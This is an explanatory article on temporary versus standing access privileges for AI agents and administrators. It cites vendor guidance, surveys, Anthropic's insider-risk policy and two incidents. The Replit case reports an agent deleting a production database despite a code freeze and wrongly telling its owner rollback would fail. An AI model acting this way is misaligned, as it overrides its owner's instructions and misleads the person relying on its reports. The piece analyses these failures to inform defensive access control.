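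Bradbury, the security chief at Okta, which sells identity-management software, suggests that companies study which permissions their administrators use most and put those in a custom role. Administrators would then request the more powerful, less frequently used permissions when they need them, and two people would authorize each request. This works well for administrators who rarely do anything dangerous. It is less helpful for the pipeline agent in a week when it rewrites production tables every night, because its most dangerous permission is then also one of its most used.

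An attacker can simply request the privilege, and the defence against this is independent approval based on evidence that the agent didn't supply. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes the abuse of temporary cloud privileges under *Temporary Elevated Cloud Access*, which covers both just-in-time roles and impersonation. MITRE notes that some companies require manual approval while others grant requests automatically, and advises considering manual approval. It also recommends limiting which accounts can take on extra roles or impersonate others. The entry shows that security specialists recognise the danger, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed this way.

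Mistakes the agent makes while its access is approved do less harm if they can be reversed. The company could let the agent mark rows as deleted and have a separate service remove them 30 days later, or copy each table before a repair begins. It must also prevent the agent from deleting those copies, which PocketOS's agent was able to do.

If the agent sends customers' addresses to an outsider, nobody can reverse the leak, even by restoring the table. Read access to personal data can therefore be more dangerous than write access, although companies often treat it as safer. Elastic least privilege, for example, gives reading a third of the weight of writing and relies on its rule against dangerous combinations to prevent leaks.

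### Whether eligibility is itself a standing privilege

An agent that is eligible for a role doesn't have standing privilege in the strict sense, but its right to request the role is permanent, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets that right too.

Eligibility for a role is more useful to an attacker when a bad request is more likely to be approved. With automatic approval, eligibility is close to a permanent role with a two-minute delay. If an approver refuses nearly every bad request, eligibility is of little use to an attacker until the agent's next genuine repair. A company that replaces 50 permanent roles with 50 eligible ones can't tell how much safer it is without knowing how its approvers decide.

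Even with automatic approval, eligibility forces an attacker to request access before writing to the table, and the provisioning service records the request. The company can set an alarm for any request that arrives when no load has failed. With a permanent role, the attacker needs no request, so the company has to find the attack among the agent's ordinary database calls.

Anthropic had to decide how to treat eligible people in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic divided insider risk into two kinds:

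- **Basic insider risk** came from people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** came from anyone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

The ASL-3 security standard then in force required protection only against basic insiders. Under it, an employee who could request access for an hour was in the same group as one who had permanent access. The group might have been large, because the definition refers to systems that process the weights rather than permission to read the weights themselves.

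Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published plans to replace persistent, high-privilege access to its weights with temporary access that another employee approves. The two positions are compatible, because temporary access protects better against an outsider with a stolen account than against an employee who is allowed to request it and can give a believable reason.

Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders had little to do with how well temporary access works. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats them) than by using stolen weights, and that the few employees who could steal the weights didn't significantly change the risk. For AI systems that do AI research, it was mainly concerned about sabotage by the systems themselves. The definition is good evidence that Anthropic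 saw eligible staff as highly trusted, but it doesn't measure how much eligibility reduces risk.

That definition no longer applies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on a page Anthropic updated on 2 December. It doesn't divide insiders by type of access. Its industry-wide recommendations say that once AI can automate the work of large research teams or dramatically speed up AI progress, developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that cover everyone up to the chief executive, but it doesn't commit to meeting the recommendations on its own.

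This standard is harder to meet than making access temporary. A chief executive who must request access each time, but whose staff always approve, has much the same power as before. The newer policy also covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict and compartmentalise such systems and review their code. For an agent, that would mean limiting the roles it can request as well as the roles it holds.

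### Activating a role or creating permissions afresh

Products marketed as providing zero standing privilege differ in what they leave in place between tasks. According to *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)* (Flaster, 2024), most of them give the user temporary access to an existing role or account, which keeps its privileges after the user has finished. Flaster, writing for the access-management company CyberArk, argues that only a system that creates new permissions for each task and deletes them afterwards provides zero standing privilege. Gartner uses the same definition.

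Flaster worries that an attacker could use the existing role or account without the request process. For example, an attacker might take over the system that manages the company's identities, or a role that can change access policies.

Deleting roles between tasks wouldn't stop an attacker who can change access policies, because they could create a new role about as easily as use an old one. It would stop an attacker who can add members to a group but can't create roles, or one who steals the password of a privileged account that nobody is using. Those attacks are realistic, so the benefit is real but smaller than Flaster suggests.

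The mechanism also affects how much standing access is left to steal. A direct grant in Google Cloud comes close to creating a new permission each time, because the role binding exists only during the repair. A table-writer role in AWS, a table-writing service account in Google Cloud and a group of table writers keep their write access all week, even when nobody is using them.

The company could have its provisioning service create a service account for each repair, give it the writing role and delete it afterwards. This would leave no privileged account to steal between repairs. But the provisioning service would need permanent permission to create accounts and assign roles, so the standing privilege would move to that service.

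Some privileged accounts have to remain. Flaster's example is the root user of an AWS account, which the customer can't delete. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows machines, and many organisations recovered by using emergency accounts with standing access.

Bradbury also considers zero standing privilege an ideal and recommends aiming for "near zero". He points out that most systems require at least one administrator account that a person can sign in to. Software was further from zero in 2024. Flaster wrote that most programs still identified themselves to each other with passwords and long-lived keys, so a company could remove every engineer's permanent role and still have many permanent secrets that open privileged accounts.

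### Replit's deleted database

Two incidents from 2025 are useful tests of the argument because, in both, an AI coding tool had legitimate access and no thief was involved.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an AI, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The database held executives' contact details, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. Lemkin had built the app and its database inside Replit and had been working with the agent for nine days.

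Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, an instruction to stop making changes. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the incident, notes that the agent had orders not to touch anything. But these orders did not change the agent's permissions, so it could still delete the data.

Temporary access would probably have prevented this deletion. During the freeze, the agent had no approved task that required write access to the production database. If Lemkin had let the agent's access expire and required his approval to renew it, the command would have failed. With automatic approval, the agent could have requested access again and deleted the database a few minutes later.

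Before the freeze, temporary access would have helped much less. Lemkin wanted the agent to build the app, so he would probably have approved most of its requests, and an accidental deletion during that work would have happened while the agent had approved access.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, according to The Stack. An agent developing an app would then work on a separate copy of the data and couldn't reach the live database at any time. This limits what the agent can reach instead of how long it has access, which suits an agent that works for hours. Temporary access could still be useful when someone moves a finished change into production.

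Replit also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to live code, according to Fortune (2025). The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. An owner who believed the agent might not have tried to recover it, so a company that relies on backups should test them itself.

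### The AWS disruption and Kiro

The facts of the AWS incident are in dispute. In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper cited four unnamed people and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

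Amazon blames user error, not the AI, for the disruption. It says someone had misconfigured a role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report that a second incident affected AWS.

An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, and users configure which actions it can take.

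The difference between the two accounts matters less for access control than for Amazon's reputation, because in both the role gave whoever or whatever was using it more power than the job required. In the newspaper's account, the agent made a bad decision and had the permissions to carry it out, while in Amazon's account the permissions were at fault.

A time limit on that role probably wouldn't have prevented the disruption. The engineer was using the role when it happened, so a temporary version would have been active and just as broad. An approver might have noticed that the role was too broad, but Amazon says the role's permissions were unexpected, so an approver who saw only its name could easily have missed the problem. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion that the Financial Times described, and requiring separate approval for the deletion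 might also have prevented it.

Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule would be stronger if the peer reviewed the planned change, because a colleague who only approves an hour of access can't prevent a deletion that the agent decides on 20 minutes later.

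| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | During a freeze, with no approved changes | While an engineer was using the role for work |
| A time limit alone | Would probably have prevented it | Would probably have changed nothing |
| Narrower scope | Would have prevented it, if the agent couldn't reach the production database | Would have prevented the reported deletion |
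| The company's remedy | Separate development and production databases | Peer review for production access |

### How many organisations use temporary access

Virkkula (2019), in *Gartner: standing privileges in IT are a risk*, quotes a Gartner forecast that 40% of privileged access activity would use just-in-time elevation with zero standing privilege by 2022, up from 10% in 2019. Virkkula worked for SSH, which sells a just-in-time access product and so had a reason to publicise the forecast.

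For CyberArk's *New Study*, published in January 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 US workers in security, infrastructure and software jobs in November 2025. Only 1% said their organisations had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model, and 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on.

Gartner's 40% and CyberArk's 1% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the forecast failed. Gartner forecast a share of activity, while CyberArk counted organisations that had finished the change. A company that uses temporary access for 90% of its privileged work would add to Gartner's figure but not to CyberArk's.

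The 91% figure is a better comparison, but it doesn't settle the question either. If those organisations had made exactly half of their access temporary and the other 9% had made all of theirs temporary, the average would be:

(91% × 50%) + (9% × 100%) = 54.5%

That is the highest average consistent with the survey, and the true figure could be far lower, since "at least half" includes organisations where all access is always on. The share of access also isn't the share of activity, because people may use some permanent accounts every day and others hardly at all. The survey therefore doesn't disprove Gartner's 40%, but it shows that standing privilege was still common three years after the forecast date.

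CyberArk sells products for managing privileged access, so it benefits if companies believe they are behind. The 1% is about five of the 500 respondents, and the result depends heavily on what respondents understood by "fully" and "modern". By Flaster's strict definition, an organisation that only activates existing roles wouldn't have reached zero standing privilege, however short its grants were.

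CyberArk's survey also found that 45% of organisations apply the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people, and that 33% lack clear policies on AI access. Using the same controls is better than having none, but an approval process designed for people may not be able to handle the number of requests an agent can make.

Although 76% of respondents said their organisations' strategies for privileged access were ready for AI, cloud and mixed environments, 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to work faster, and 54% said their organisations find unmanaged privileged accounts and secrets every week. A company could make every role it knows about temporary and still have standing privilege in accounts that nobody has recorded.
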